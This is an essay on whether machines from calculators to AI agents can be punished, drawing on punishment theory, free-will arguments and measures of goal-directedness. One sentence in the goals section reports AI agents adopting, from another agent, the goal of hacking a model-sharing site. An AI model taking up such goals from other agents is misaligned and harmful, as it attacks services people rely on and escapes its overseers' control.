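# Can a calculator or a chess engine be punished?

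## What punishment is and which machines are being judged

Punishment is something meant to be unwelcome that an authority imposes on a target for breaking a norm. People punish each other, and they also speak of punishing dogs, companies and occasionally machines. Whether anyone can really punish a machine depends partly on what punishment is and partly on how much agency the machine has. Agency is the capacity to select actions because of their expected results. The machines considered here range from pocket calculators and chess engines to AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

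A woman adds up her receipts on a pocket calculator, and it displays 412 instead of the correct total, 421. She discovers the mistake after sending off her tax return, swears at the calculator and smashes it with a hammer. She might well say that she punished it. For that to be true, the calculator would have to have broken a rule that applied to it, and she would need some authority under that rule. Smashing it would also have to be bad for the calculator itself, not just for its resale value, or she would at least have to intend it to be.

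### The standard definition

Philosophers usually start from a list of five conditions. Flew (1954), in *The Justification of Punishment*, drew it up; Benn, in *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment*, restated it four years later; and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave it the wording that Abbott and Sarch (2019) borrow for their study of whether the criminal law should punish AI. In Hart's version, punishment

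- involves pain or some other consequence that people normally consider unpleasant;
- answers an offence against legal rules;
- falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence;
- comes from human beings other than the offender, who administer it intentionally;
- comes from an authority under the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

Flew was more liberal about the rules, counting those of a school or a trade union as well as those of a state. He also warned that the list has no "unanimity rule". People can correctly call something punishment when it misses one of the conditions, though the case is then non-standard. So it matters which conditions the smashing misses, and by how much.

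The unpleasantness condition causes the most trouble with machines. Hart's phrase "normally considered unpleasant" refers to what people in general think, so, read literally, hitting a calculator with a hammer meets the condition. Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, shows why this reading fails, using two invented tourists. A vegan breaks the law in a farming country and must take part in a harvest festival of slaughter and feasting, which the locals love. That looks like punishment, though hardly anyone there would find it unpleasant. A meat-eater breaks the law in a vegan country and gets two weeks on a meat-rich diet, which she enjoys. Calling that punishment would be bizarre. Punishment therefore seems to depend on how things go for the target. The target need not feel anything, since a state that sedates an offender and kills her in her sleep has surely punished her. But she had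 a stake, something that can go better or worse for her and not only for an owner, and nobody has given a reason to think that a calculator has one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised March 2026) requires only that the punisher intend the treatment to be burdensome. Whether the blow counts as punishment then depends partly on what the owner believes. She can intend it to burden the calculator only if, at that moment, she thinks the calculator can be burdened.

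Smashing the calculator also isn't punishment because the calculator committed no offence. Flew remarks that a term at an old-fashioned boarding school may be nastier than a spell in a modern prison, but it is a punishment only if the pupil was sent there for an offence. Displaying 412 is an error rather than an offence, because the rule that calculators should add correctly is a rule for manufacturers, and no one has ever addressed it to a calculator.

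In a thin sense, the blow fell on the offender, because the woman hit the device that produced the error and not the one next to it. Thomsen is more specific and requires that the target be morally responsible for the wrongdoing, or that the punisher suppose so. Because Hart allows for a "supposed" offender, a wrongful conviction can still count as punishment. Oddly, this also means that if the woman sincerely believed the calculator had set out to cheat her, her own mistake would supply both the offence and the offender.

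She does not object to the requirement of a human punisher. Flew uses it to exclude natural consequences, such as the gout that follows from too much port. The requirement restricts who can punish but leaves open who or what can be punished. In Nayfeld's revision of Hart, punishment falls on "a being". So the definition does not exclude machines by stipulation.

A machine's owner lacks the authority to punish it. Flew calls direct action by an aggrieved person revenge, and owning a machine gives someone the right to dispose of it, not an official role under rules the machine has broken. This lack of authority may not be a serious problem, however, because Thomsen doubts that punishment needs authority at all, citing a child who punishes a parent with a week of icy silence.

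Many recent writers also require punishment to express censure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats condemnation as the feature that separates punishment from a parking ticket, which may deter people without expressing disapproval of them. The woman expressed disapproval when she swore at the calculator, but there was nobody to receive it.

A legislature could fix much of this by passing a Calculator Act that forbids calculators to display false totals and lets inspectors destroy an offending device after a hearing and a formal reprimand. The Act would supply a rule, an authority and an official condemnation. But no statute could make destruction unwelcome to the calculator, or give it any way to take the rule into account when its circuit produced 412.

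### What looks like punishment and is not

If the woman had replaced a failing battery, she would have been repairing the calculator, and whether it minded would have been irrelevant to her purpose. If she had thrown it away so that nobody else would rely on it, she would have been disabling it. Hanna's *Why Punitive Intent Matters* offers a way to distinguish such acts from punishment. People punish only if harming someone is among their reasons for acting; knowing that their treatment will cause harm is not enough. A court knows that confinement harms both a culpable killer it imprisons and a mentally ill killer it commits to a psychiatric hospital, but it typically punishes only the culpable one. Likewise, someone who switches off a machine only because it is dangerous is not punishing it.

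Compensation fails the same test, since its purpose is to make up for a loss. Benn notes that a man who commits an assault may go to prison and also owe damages. The calculator's owner could have asked the shop for a refund, but the shop would have paid it, not the calculator. She was probably venting her anger, as she might have by smashing a plate.

Psychologists who study learning use "punishment" in a different sense, to mean any consequence of a behaviour that makes the behaviour rarer. This requires no offence, authority or intent, so burning your feet on hot asphalt counts as punishment if it makes you walk barefoot less often. A prison sentence that leaves a burglar burgling as often as before is punishment in the legal sense but not in the psychologist's. It matters which sense engineers have in mind when they say they "punish" a program during training, because the psychologist's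 is much easier to satisfy.

### What punishment is for

People who agree on what punishment is still disagree about its purpose.

Retribution means punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it. Abbott and Sarch illustrate this with a murderer who committed his crime decades ago, is too infirm to reoffend and would be punished in secret. Punishing him would not prevent any crimes, so any remaining reason to punish him is retributive. Some retributivists hold that an offender deserves punishment because he took an unfair advantage over people who restrain themselves and obey the law. Others hold that he owes his victims a moral debt. Many philosophers who do not accept desert as a reason to punish still accept it as a limit on punishing for other reasons. For example, it would be wrong to execute a jaywalker even if this saved lives by deterring other pedestrians.

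Deterrence works by threat. Lawyers call it specific when punishing offenders discourages those same offenders, and general when it discourages other people. Benn thought the threat matters most, and that every punishment an authority has to carry out is to that extent "an admission of failure". General deterrence can work even if the threat could not have deterred the person punished. Bentham argued that punishing children and the insane was pointless because threats do not deter them. Hart replied that punishing them might still make normal people more law-abiding, though that would not settle whether it was fair.

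Rehabilitation changes offenders so that they no longer want to offend. Benn counts criminals as reformed only if they feel remorse and stop because their acts were wrong. Those who stop because they conclude that crime does not benefit them are merely deterred. Benn also holds that a reform programme belongs to the theory of punishment only if its designers expect the hardship itself to reform the offender. Teaching a prisoner a trade is therefore not part of the punishment, though it may do more good than imprisonment.

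Incapacitation takes away the offender's means of offending, through prison, deportation or death. It doesn't require the offender to understand anything, since a locked door holds even someone who doesn't know why it is locked. Partly for that reason, it resembles quarantine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records arguments that it is not a genuinely punitive aim.

In moral communication theories, punishment is a message of censure. Some theorists think the message is for the community, but the legal philosopher R. A. Duff thinks it is chiefly for the offender, whom punishment should persuade to recognise the wrong, repent and make amends. Punishment then resembles a secular penance. Critics ask why the message requires hardship when a judge could simply pronounce it. Duff answers that the burden keeps the offender's attention on the crime and serves as a serious apology.

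### The five systems

A pocket calculator turns key presses into a result by a fixed procedure built into its circuits, so the same keys pressed from the same starting state give the same display. A wrong total comes from a mistyped figure, a design flaw or a failing part. The calculator keeps no record of whether anyone was pleased with its answer.

A classical chess engine works by searching a tree of positions. From the current position it generates the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores how good a position is for one side, based on things like material and king safety. It then works backwards from these scores to choose a move. Suppose one move allows replies worth +3 and −9 to the engine, and another allows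 replies worth +1 and +0.5. The engine scores each move by its worst case, −9 and +0.5, and plays the second. Programmers set the formula beforehand, and losing a game does not alter it.

A neural chess engine evaluates positions with a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network estimates who is winning and sometimes also suggests which moves to examine. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules and learned its weights by playing millions of games against itself. Stockfish, a widely used free engine, has combined a small network with a conventional tree search since 2020. The weights normally stay fixed during a match, so losing doesn't change them unless someone trains the network again.

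A program that learns from reward signals acts, receives a number, and adjusts its weights to make behaviour followed by high numbers more likely and behaviour followed by low numbers less likely. AlphaZero was trained this way, with the result of each game as the signal. The fact that a low number changes behaviour does not show that it is a penalty, meaning something unwelcome that a punisher imposes.

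An agent built on a language model has more parts. Developers train the model, a neural network, to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then use examples and reward signals to train it to follow instructions. Surrounding software gives the model a task in words and access to tools such as a web browser. The software carries out the actions the model writes and returns the results as more text, repeating this until the task ends. In most such agents, the model's weights do not change during the task, and the agent carries information from one step to the next in the running text and any notes it has saved.

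### Doing wrong and being wronged

Abbott and Sarch distinguish two objections to punishing a machine. The first is that the machine did nothing wrong, because it is not the kind of thing that can. The second is that the punishment would wrong the machine. They think the serious objection is that AI cannot weigh reasons and so cannot be culpable, and that a criminal law that condemns the non-culpable defeats its own purpose. They are not worried about unfairness to the AI, because they hold that it has no feelings, interests or well-being that could be harmed. They mostly assert this rather than argue for it, and they concede that matters would change if AIs could feel pleasure and pain, as many animals can.

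Animals show that a being can have one of the two capacities without the other. A dog cannot commit a crime, but someone who tortures it to frighten other dog owners into using a leash wrongs the dog. An ordinary adult has both capacities and a calculator has neither. It is harder to picture a system that understands rules and weighs reasons well enough to be culpable, but for which nothing ever goes better or worse. Such a system might earn blame, but no penalty could be a hardship to it. Smashing something that cannot be wronged may still be wrong for other reasons, most obviously when it belongs to someone else.

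### The questions to ask

Someone who has to judge a particular system can put these questions in order:

1. Is the proposed treatment punishment at all? It must be meant as unwelcome to the system, and an authority must impose it because the system broke a norm. If not, it is repair, disabling or something else, and calls for a different justification.
2. Does the system have goals, in the sense of states of affairs that its behaviour is organised to bring about across varied circumstances?
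3. Does it have a stake, so that something can go badly for the system itself?
4. Can a penalty reach it, so that the penalty or the threat of it makes a difference to what the system does?
5. Can the system deserve blame for what it did?
6. By which value system, meaning which set of norms and aims, is the judge assessing the punishment, and which of the earlier answers does that value system require to be yes?

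## Whether being determined or programmed rules out punishment

People who think it absurd to punish a machine usually say that it could not have done anything else, or that it was only pursuing aims someone gave it. Neither point is among the six questions above. Both come from serious arguments about free will that philosophers developed for human beings, so anyone who uses them to excuse a calculator has to explain why they don't also excuse its owner.

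### Being unable to do otherwise

A calculator is deterministic in the sense that the same key presses always produce the same display. In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, van Inwagen (1975) used "determinism" for the broader claim that a complete description of the whole world at one instant, together with the laws of physics, entails the complete description at any other. To argue that determinism is incompatible with free will, he imagined a judge who could spare a condemned criminal by raising his right hand at a certain moment. The judge thought it over calmly, under no pressure, and kept his hand down.

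1. If determinism is true, the state of the world before the judge's birth and the laws of physics together entail the state of the world at that moment.
2. If the judge had raised his hand, the state of the world at that moment would have been different.
3. So if he could have raised it, he could have made the true description of that moment false.
4. The distant past and the laws entail that description, so he could also have made the combined statement of the past and the laws false.
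5. The past before his birth was already settled, so he could have done this only by making the laws false.
6. Nobody can make a law of physics false.
7. So if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

According to the consequence argument, if determinism is true, our acts follow from the distant past and the laws of nature, and since we control neither, we could not have acted otherwise. Peter van Inwagen illustrates this with a judge who could have prevented an execution by raising his hand but did not raise it. If determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand. The argument works equally well for a chess engine that did not make a particular pawn move.

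The standard later version relies on the rule that N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*) together imply N*q*, where N*p* means "*p* is true, and nobody has ever had any choice about it". Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, discusses a counterexample in which a woman could toss a coin but doesn't. Let *p* be "the coin does not land heads" and *q* be "nobody tosses the coin". She can't make *p* false, because tossing the coin would not guarantee heads. She can't make "if *p* then *q*" false either, because tossing would not guarantee tails. But she can make *q* false by tossing the coin. The usual repair is to read N*p* more strictly, as requiring that nobody can act in such a way that *p* might be false. Gustafsson shows that only one of the two premises, the fixity of the past or the fixity of the laws, needs this stricter reading.

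So the logic can be fixed, and opponents have to attack the premises. Most are compatibilists, who hold "that free will is compatible with determinism" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compatibilism*, 2004). They traditionally deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, and Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, note that each denial has a theoretical drawback. For example, if the past is fixed and the judge could still have acted in a way that would mean the laws were false, he seems to have had the power to break a law of nature.

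If the argument is sound and the world is deterministic, no murderer could have refrained from murder, and the murderer's excuse is as good as the calculator's. Excusing only the calculator because its outputs are determined would require human choices to be undetermined, which nobody has established. Even if they are, an engineer could remove that difference by wiring a source of random noise into the machine.

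*I Could Not Have Done Otherwise, So What?* (Daniel Dennett, 1984) questioned whether the ability to do otherwise matters. When Martin Luther said that he could do no other, he was taking responsibility for his stand. Dennett hoped that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars, and he saw no reason why this should make his refusal any less his own. He thought it pointless to ask whether someone could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, because those never recur. After a bad act, people want to know whether the person would do it again in similar circumstances. That question makes sense for deterministic machines too. If a chess engine misses a checkmate, its programmer can move one pawn or give it two more seconds, and see whether it misses the checkmate again.

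Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, replies that Dennett attacks the wrong premise. "Could have done otherwise" may mean that a person might have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances, or that the person was able to act differently. He says incompatibilists start from the second meaning, and he argues separately that fault requires this ability. Suppose Henry promises to feed a cat, goes to Camp David instead, and the cat starves. If that is Henry's fault, he should have fed the cat, so "you should feed the cat" was the right advice. It can't have been right unless he was able to follow it. A person may be at fault because of an ability he had earlier. An ambulance driver too drugged to remember an address is still at fault, because he was able not to take the drug.

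The weak point is the assumption that advice can be right only if the person is able to follow it. In a case of the kind Harry Frankfurt made famous, a neurosurgeon stands by, ready to alter Henry's brain if he decides to stay with the cat, but he never wavers and she never does anything. Henry was unable to stay, yet he left for exactly the reasons he would have had without her. Van Inwagen accepts that "stay at home" was not the right advice in this case. This is hard to believe, since the neurosurgeon made no difference to anything Henry thought, wanted or did. Whoever is right, the dispute does not depend on what Henry is made of.

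### Aims that came from someone else

A programmer wrote the classical engine's evaluation function, and the engine had no control over it. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that people are in the same position. His Basic Argument can be put in six steps.

1. People do what they do because of the way they are.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for the way they are, at least in certain crucial mental respects.
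3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have intentionally made themselves that way.
4. But they could have done so only in the light of preferences and values they already had.
5. So they must also be responsible for those earlier preferences and values, which means having chosen them in the light of still earlier ones.
6. This series of choices has no first member, so nobody can be truly responsible for anything.

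The argument doesn't depend on determinism, because people are no more responsible for random events that shaped their character than for their genes. Strawson's notion of "true" responsibility is very strong: it is the kind that would make it at least intelligible that God could justly punish some people with eternal torment in hell. If nobody has it, then it is ultimately as just to punish people for their hair colour as for their actions.

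Compatibilists reject step 2. They think people can be responsible for what they do without having made their own characters, as long as their actions weren't caused by certain constraints, such as kleptomania, threats or commands planted under hypnosis. Strawson agrees that people can be responsible in this weaker sense, but says many compatibilists happily admit that it would not justify hell. Whether punishment requires a stronger kind of responsibility depends on its purpose. If the aim is to deter fraud, it doesn't matter whether fraudsters created their own greed. Retributivists rely more on the stronger kind, and without it their case for punishing humans weakens along with their case for punishing machines.

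A machine's aims differ from most people's in that a designer chose them. Opponents of compatibilism often cite such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes them as especially troubling for several leading compatibilist theories. Suppose a neurosurgeon secretly implants a love of fraud in an honest man, who then carefully plans and commits a fraud. Some compatibilists would still hold him responsible, because he now acts on his own desires and reasons well about them. Others would excuse him because of how he came by those desires. If they are right, deliberate design could excuse a machine where an ordinary upbringing would not excuse a person. But that excuse would depend on how the aims were acquired, so it would also cover the man, and it would apply to a calculator only if the calculator had aims.

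### What a program needs in order to have options

The computer scientist John McCarthy looked for the simplest thing that could count as free will in a deterministic world. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, splits a decision into two parts. One part works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to. The other picks the action with the preferred result and carries it out. For two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, in a situation *s*, his rule amounts to this:

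Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and otherwise *a*₂.

Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that would follow from doing action *a* in situation *s*. It gives an outcome for every action but does not specify which action will happen, so this part of the theory is not deterministic. The rule for choosing then determines which action is taken. In McCarthy's example, greedy John can act to end up with either two million dollars or one million. He prefers more wealth to less, so he takes the two million. His choice is determined, but he had two options, because the process that produced the choice compared them.

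The program must therefore contain some representation of alternative actions, a model of their consequences, even a rough one, and preferences that decide between them. Classical chess engines qualify because their tree search supplies all three. A calculator doesn't qualify. When someone enters 412 + 9, its circuits carry out one procedure and display 421. It never represents displaying 421 and displaying 420 as two things it might do, or ranks what would follow from each. Long division comes closest, because many calculators divide by subtracting repeatedly and checking whether they have gone below zero, but this only checks an intermediate number and doesn't compare the results of different actions.

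McCarthy's criterion concerns what happens inside the program. One noughts-and-crosses program might look ahead, while another looks up each position in a table and plays the move listed there. Only the first has options in his sense, even if both play identical games. Chess programs also lack options in this sense when they look up endgame positions with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy conjectured that a successful program for the full game of chess would have to look ahead, but neural networks can now play strong chess by choosing a move directly from the current position. A network that does this without comparing moves doesn't meet his criterion, even if it plays well.

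The AI researcher David McAllester (2005) makes a similar argument in a computer science blog post, *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* He says that an engine still has options before it finishes calculating, in the sense that several moves are legal. A reader objected that by this standard a thrown rock is free, because it too could go in various directions. The objection works if having options just means that an observer can list several possible outcomes, but not against McCarthy's version, because nothing in the rock computes where it would land on each path and selects a path on that basis.

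McCarthy did not think this was enough for praise or blame, which he said need further structure, such as good and bad actions or outcomes. But he pointed out that one traditional legal test of insanity is whether the defendant could understand the nature and consequences of the act, which is close to his own criterion. That test concerns the defendant's capacity to understand and does not involve determinism.

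### An engine that breaks ties at random

Suppose a computer chess tournament forbids players to repeat a position before move 30. Two engines reach the same position on move 20. Both give a score of 0.00 to two moves, a knight move that repeats an earlier position and a bishop move that doesn't. Every other move scores −0.40 or worse.

Engine A breaks ties with a pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. Its programmer fixed the seed at 7, so it plays the same knight move in all 1,000 replays from the same starting state. Engine B breaks ties with a chip that measures electrical noise, which we assume is truly undetermined. It plays the knight move in about 500 of 1,000 replays. In the actual game, both engines play the knight move, and the arbiter wants to punish them.

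Unlike A, B might have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, but it is no more punishable. Its scores did not favour the knight move, and no representation of the rule affected the scores or the tie-break. The noise, which B did not control, determined whether it broke the rule. If there is any reason to treat B differently, it is that its offence was partly bad luck.

A programmer who wanted the engines to take the rule into account might instead subtract 0.50 from the score of any move that breaks it. Both engines would then play the bishop move every time, making them more predictable than before and also better able to respond to the rule. Whether that would be enough to make punishing them sensible is a further question, but adding the random chip does not make it any more sensible.

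### Rewards that someone fixed in advance

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, has an argument aimed specifically at systems that learn from reward. He presented it at UMass Amherst's *Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* in May 2026. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, counts an agent as morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. Reinforcement learning is the technical name for learning from reward signals. A reward function sets the signals, and the agent learns to predict how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Sripada argues from this structure:

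1. A designer, or biology, has to fix the reward function in advance. It establishes what the agent seeks for its own sake.
2. An agent that predicts reward accurately and acts without error will choose whatever brings the most reward.
3. So an agent with a bad reward function cannot knowingly and competently choose good actions that bring less reward.
4. The agent's learning cannot revise the reward function, because the reward function is the standard by which learning counts anything as an improvement.
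5. So the agent is not morally responsible for its bad actions.

If the function rewards cheese over grapes, the agent may still go for grapes by accident or because it is wrong about where they are, but it can't do so knowingly and competently. Sripada allows that the particular objects of desire may come from experience. For example, a child born with a liking for his father's company and for displays of athleticism may become devoted to the Detroit Lions. But the likings that guided this attachment were fixed beforehand.

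He considers several ways an agent might escape this constraint. Putting the agent in a vastly larger world gives it more to plan and deliberate about, but leaves the constraint in place. Having it take the recommended action with probability *x*, and the alternative with probability 1 − *x*, only makes it harder to predict. A higher-order reward function might let it choose among several ordinary reward functions, but someone would have had to set the higher-order one. Telling the agent to do whatever morality requires, and giving it the ability to work out what that is, also fails in general, because an agent told to do whatever its selfish interests require could work out the same moral principles and have no motive to follow them.

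The most interesting response draws an analogy with Bayesian learning, in which people start with some degree of belief in a claim and revise it as evidence comes in. Given enough evidence, two people who start far apart will end up close together, as long as neither began with complete certainty. Agents that start with different reward functions might likewise converge on the right aims. Sripada replies that the analogy matches up the wrong parts. Degrees of belief change through learning, so they correspond to the agent's learned predictions and habits of action. The reward function corresponds to the standard used to judge the accuracy of those beliefs, which evidence doesn't change. One such standard is the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and lower is better.

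These replies are convincing, so a compatibilist does better to question the move from steps 3 and 4 to step 5. Any agent who acts knowingly, without error, and on what it most cares about will fail to do what it cares about less. That is true of Dennett, who could not torture someone for a thousand dollars, and it would be true of a man so cruel that he could not bring himself to spare a victim. Few people would excuse the cruel man for that reason. Sripada can answer that the man never chose his cruelty and cannot unlearn it. But that seems to excuse him only if people are responsible just for acts that come from aims they control. This is very close to step 2 of Strawson's argument, which Sripada says he doesn't need.

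It is also doubtful that an agent's reward function is the same thing as its aims. In another talk at the symposium, de Font Reaulx points out that theorists want reward to be both a simple signal that updates the learner and what the agent ultimately tries to achieve. These demands conflict. The online discussion *Human preferences as RL critic values* includes the related point that getting an AI to prefer something takes more than attaching a high reward to it. If training can leave an agent with aims that differ from its reward function, the agent might correctly predict which action would earn the most reward and competently do something else. Step 2 would then be false of it. Its aims would still come from a process it did not choose, but that is also true of people.

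Sripada thinks it plausible that humans are reinforcement learners too, though he calls this an open empirical question. If they are, his argument implies that they are no more responsible than the machines. If they are not, AlphaZero could be excused on his argument while people remain responsible, a result that neither the consequence argument nor the Basic Argument allows. The argument would still not explain what is wrong with punishing a calculator, which has no reward function and learns nothing.

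## How to test whether a system has goals

The second of the six questions is whether the system has goals. Some people say software never does, because the goal always belongs to the person using it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, thinks they are right about calculators and compilers but increasingly wrong about AI agents. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and they got it from another AI agent, not from a human. Levine adds that a mathematical answer to the sceptics would need precise definitions of goals and beliefs. Several researchers have proposed such definitions, most of which start from an idea of Daniel Dennett's.

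### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways an opponent could predict a chess computer's moves. She could take the physical stance and trace the electricity through its circuits. She could take the design stance and follow its program, which works as long as nothing breaks. Or she could take the intentional stance and work out which move would be most rational for a player that knows the position and wants to win. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's best hope was to treat them like intelligent human players.

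Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and assuming it will act to get what it wants. In chess this rarely singles out one move, but it narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour this method reliably predicts an intentional system, and he thinks being one is all it takes to have beliefs and desires. An intentional system need not be conscious or a moral agent, so passing this test does not show that a system has anything to gain or lose, or that it can deserve blame.

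The test needs a limit, or everything would pass. Dennett pointed out that the lectern he was speaking from could count as a rational agent that stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would do nothing, and the beliefs and desires were made up afterwards to fit.

### Why the calculator fails

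Saying that a calculator "wants to show the right sum" predicts its display no better than the rule "it displays the sum of the numbers entered." Both predict that it will show 421 for 412 + 9, and the rule is just as short without mentioning wants. In chess, "it wants to win" is useful because no comparably short rule leads from a position to a strong player's next move.

When the two descriptions of the calculator lead to different predictions, the one that attributes a desire to it is less accurate. Many cheap eight-digit calculators display 0.9999999 when someone divides 1 by 3 and multiplies the result by 3. A person who assumes that the calculator wants to show the right answer would expect 1, while a person who knows that it keeps only eight digits would expect 0.9999999. Similarly, the calculator in the first section was smashed because it displayed 412. Its owner had no reason to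 expect that number from a calculator that wanted to be right, but a technician who found the failing part could have predicted it.

The calculator also does nothing to get around obstacles. If one segment of the display dies, so that every 8 looks like a 6, the calculator carries on as before, because nothing inside it detects what the display shows. Its makers designed its circuits so that the right sum normally appears, but the calculator does not adjust its behaviour to make that happen.

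### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. It defines a device description as a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent description instead specifies a goal and derives the outputs from what would best achieve it.

1. List the possible device descriptions and give each a weight. Work out how probable each one makes the observed behaviour, and take the weighted average, *D*.
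2. Do the same for the agent descriptions, one for each possible goal, allowing for some rate of mistakes. Call the result *A*.
3. Start from even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = ½*A* / (½*A* + ½*D*) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it. Each agent description gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device descriptions by hundreds of millions to one. The odds also favoured them when it followed the walls. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent descriptions by about 940 to 1. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.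 The odds still favoured the agent descriptions by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach.

The method assigned a 0.92 probability of being a device to a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps. That figure means little, because both kinds of description fitted badly and the method has no option for "neither". A second triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The method classified it as an agent by a huge margin, but only because the agent descriptions allowed for changes of goal. Without that allowance, the method would have classified it as a device.

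Some cases are close. We can describe a thermostat as following the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" or as having the goal of keeping the temperature near the setting, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues also think that a description in terms of goals can suit a system that only reacts. Their example is the network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

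### Forty turns of chess

Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns (all the numbers in this example are invented). An observer who assumes that the player wants to win gives each move it actually makes a probability of 1/3. A crude device model that knows only which moves are legal gives each a probability of 1/30. Over the whole game, the evidence favours the goal by

(1/3)⁴⁰ ÷ (1/30)⁴⁰ = 10⁴⁰ to 1.

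Even an observer who at first thought the goal explanation a billion times less likely than the device explanation would end up favouring the goal explanation by 10³¹ to 1.

Now suppose the player is a deterministic engine, and the observer adds the engine's own code to her list of device models. She can predict every move with certainty by running the code, so this model gives the game a probability of 1. The goal gives it a probability of (1/3)⁴⁰, so the evidence now favours the device by 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, to 1. The observer would now classify the engine as a device instead of an agent, although the engine itself hasn't changed.

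One response is to penalise long descriptions. When Orseau and colleagues allow every computable device, they give an *L*-bit description a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Predicting each of the 40 moves with certainty rather than with probability 1/3 offsets only about 63 extra bits. If the code is a million bits longer than the description of an agent with a goal, the agent description keeps the greater weight until the observer has watched nearly 16,000 such games.

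This does not settle whether the system has a goal. An observer who has read the code has much better evidence for the device description than the moves alone provide. And "win" is a short description only because it leaves out the procedure for working out which moves are likely to win. Orseau and colleagues note that a device description could include a general "interpreter" that turns any goal into actions. The device description then never has to be longer than the goal description by more than the length of the interpreter, which limits the advantage the goal description can gain from being shorter.

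The answer therefore depends on which descriptions the observer allows and how she weighs them, but more for some machines than for others. The calculator fails the test as soon as she allows the rule of addition, which everyone who uses a calculator knows, while the chess engine fails only if she allows something close to its full program. In a classical engine, that program itself compares the positions that different moves lead to, but this doesn't settle whether the engine wants to win.

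### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. They express the goal as a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number. For a single decision, they predict each action *a* with probability

*p*(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*b*)),

where *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of *a* and the sum runs over all the available actions *b*. The number β represents how reliably the system picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best. This is the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success, so it assumes as little as possible about the system. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

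MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of ln *p*(*a*) − ln(1/*n*),

where *a* is the action the system takes and *n* is the number of actions available. If there are several decisions, their contributions are added together.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which predicts an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average of ln *p*(*a*) is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always avoids it both score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The second mouse can score this high because β can be negative. The chess player in the invented example would score 40 × ln 10, or about 92, if no other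 β predicted its moves better.

Goals that are easier to reach tend to produce lower scores, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the system was trying. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents that moved optimally around a grid with a cliff along one edge. The score was 37.8 when the goal region was one square long and 18.9 when it was four squares long.

However, MEG scores the calculator far too highly. If there are 100 million possible displays, and the goal is to display the right sum, each correct sum scores ln 10⁸, or about 18.4, which is the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic system can be maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they choose targets that exclude those actions. But a target such as "the owner's tax return is correct" excludes the display, and the calculator still gets the maximum score if the return is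 correct only when the display is. MEG measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does, and a calculator's behaviour can be very far from random without the calculator having any goals. So the score is most useful when no simple mechanical rule already predicts the system's behaviour.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that handles the tax return better. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method could mistake the rock for an agent because it considers only what a system actually does.

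In one example, a mouse stands on ice with a square on either side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse goes right. The experimenters then change this probability to 0.1 and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If it starts going left, getting the cheese was a reason for its choice.

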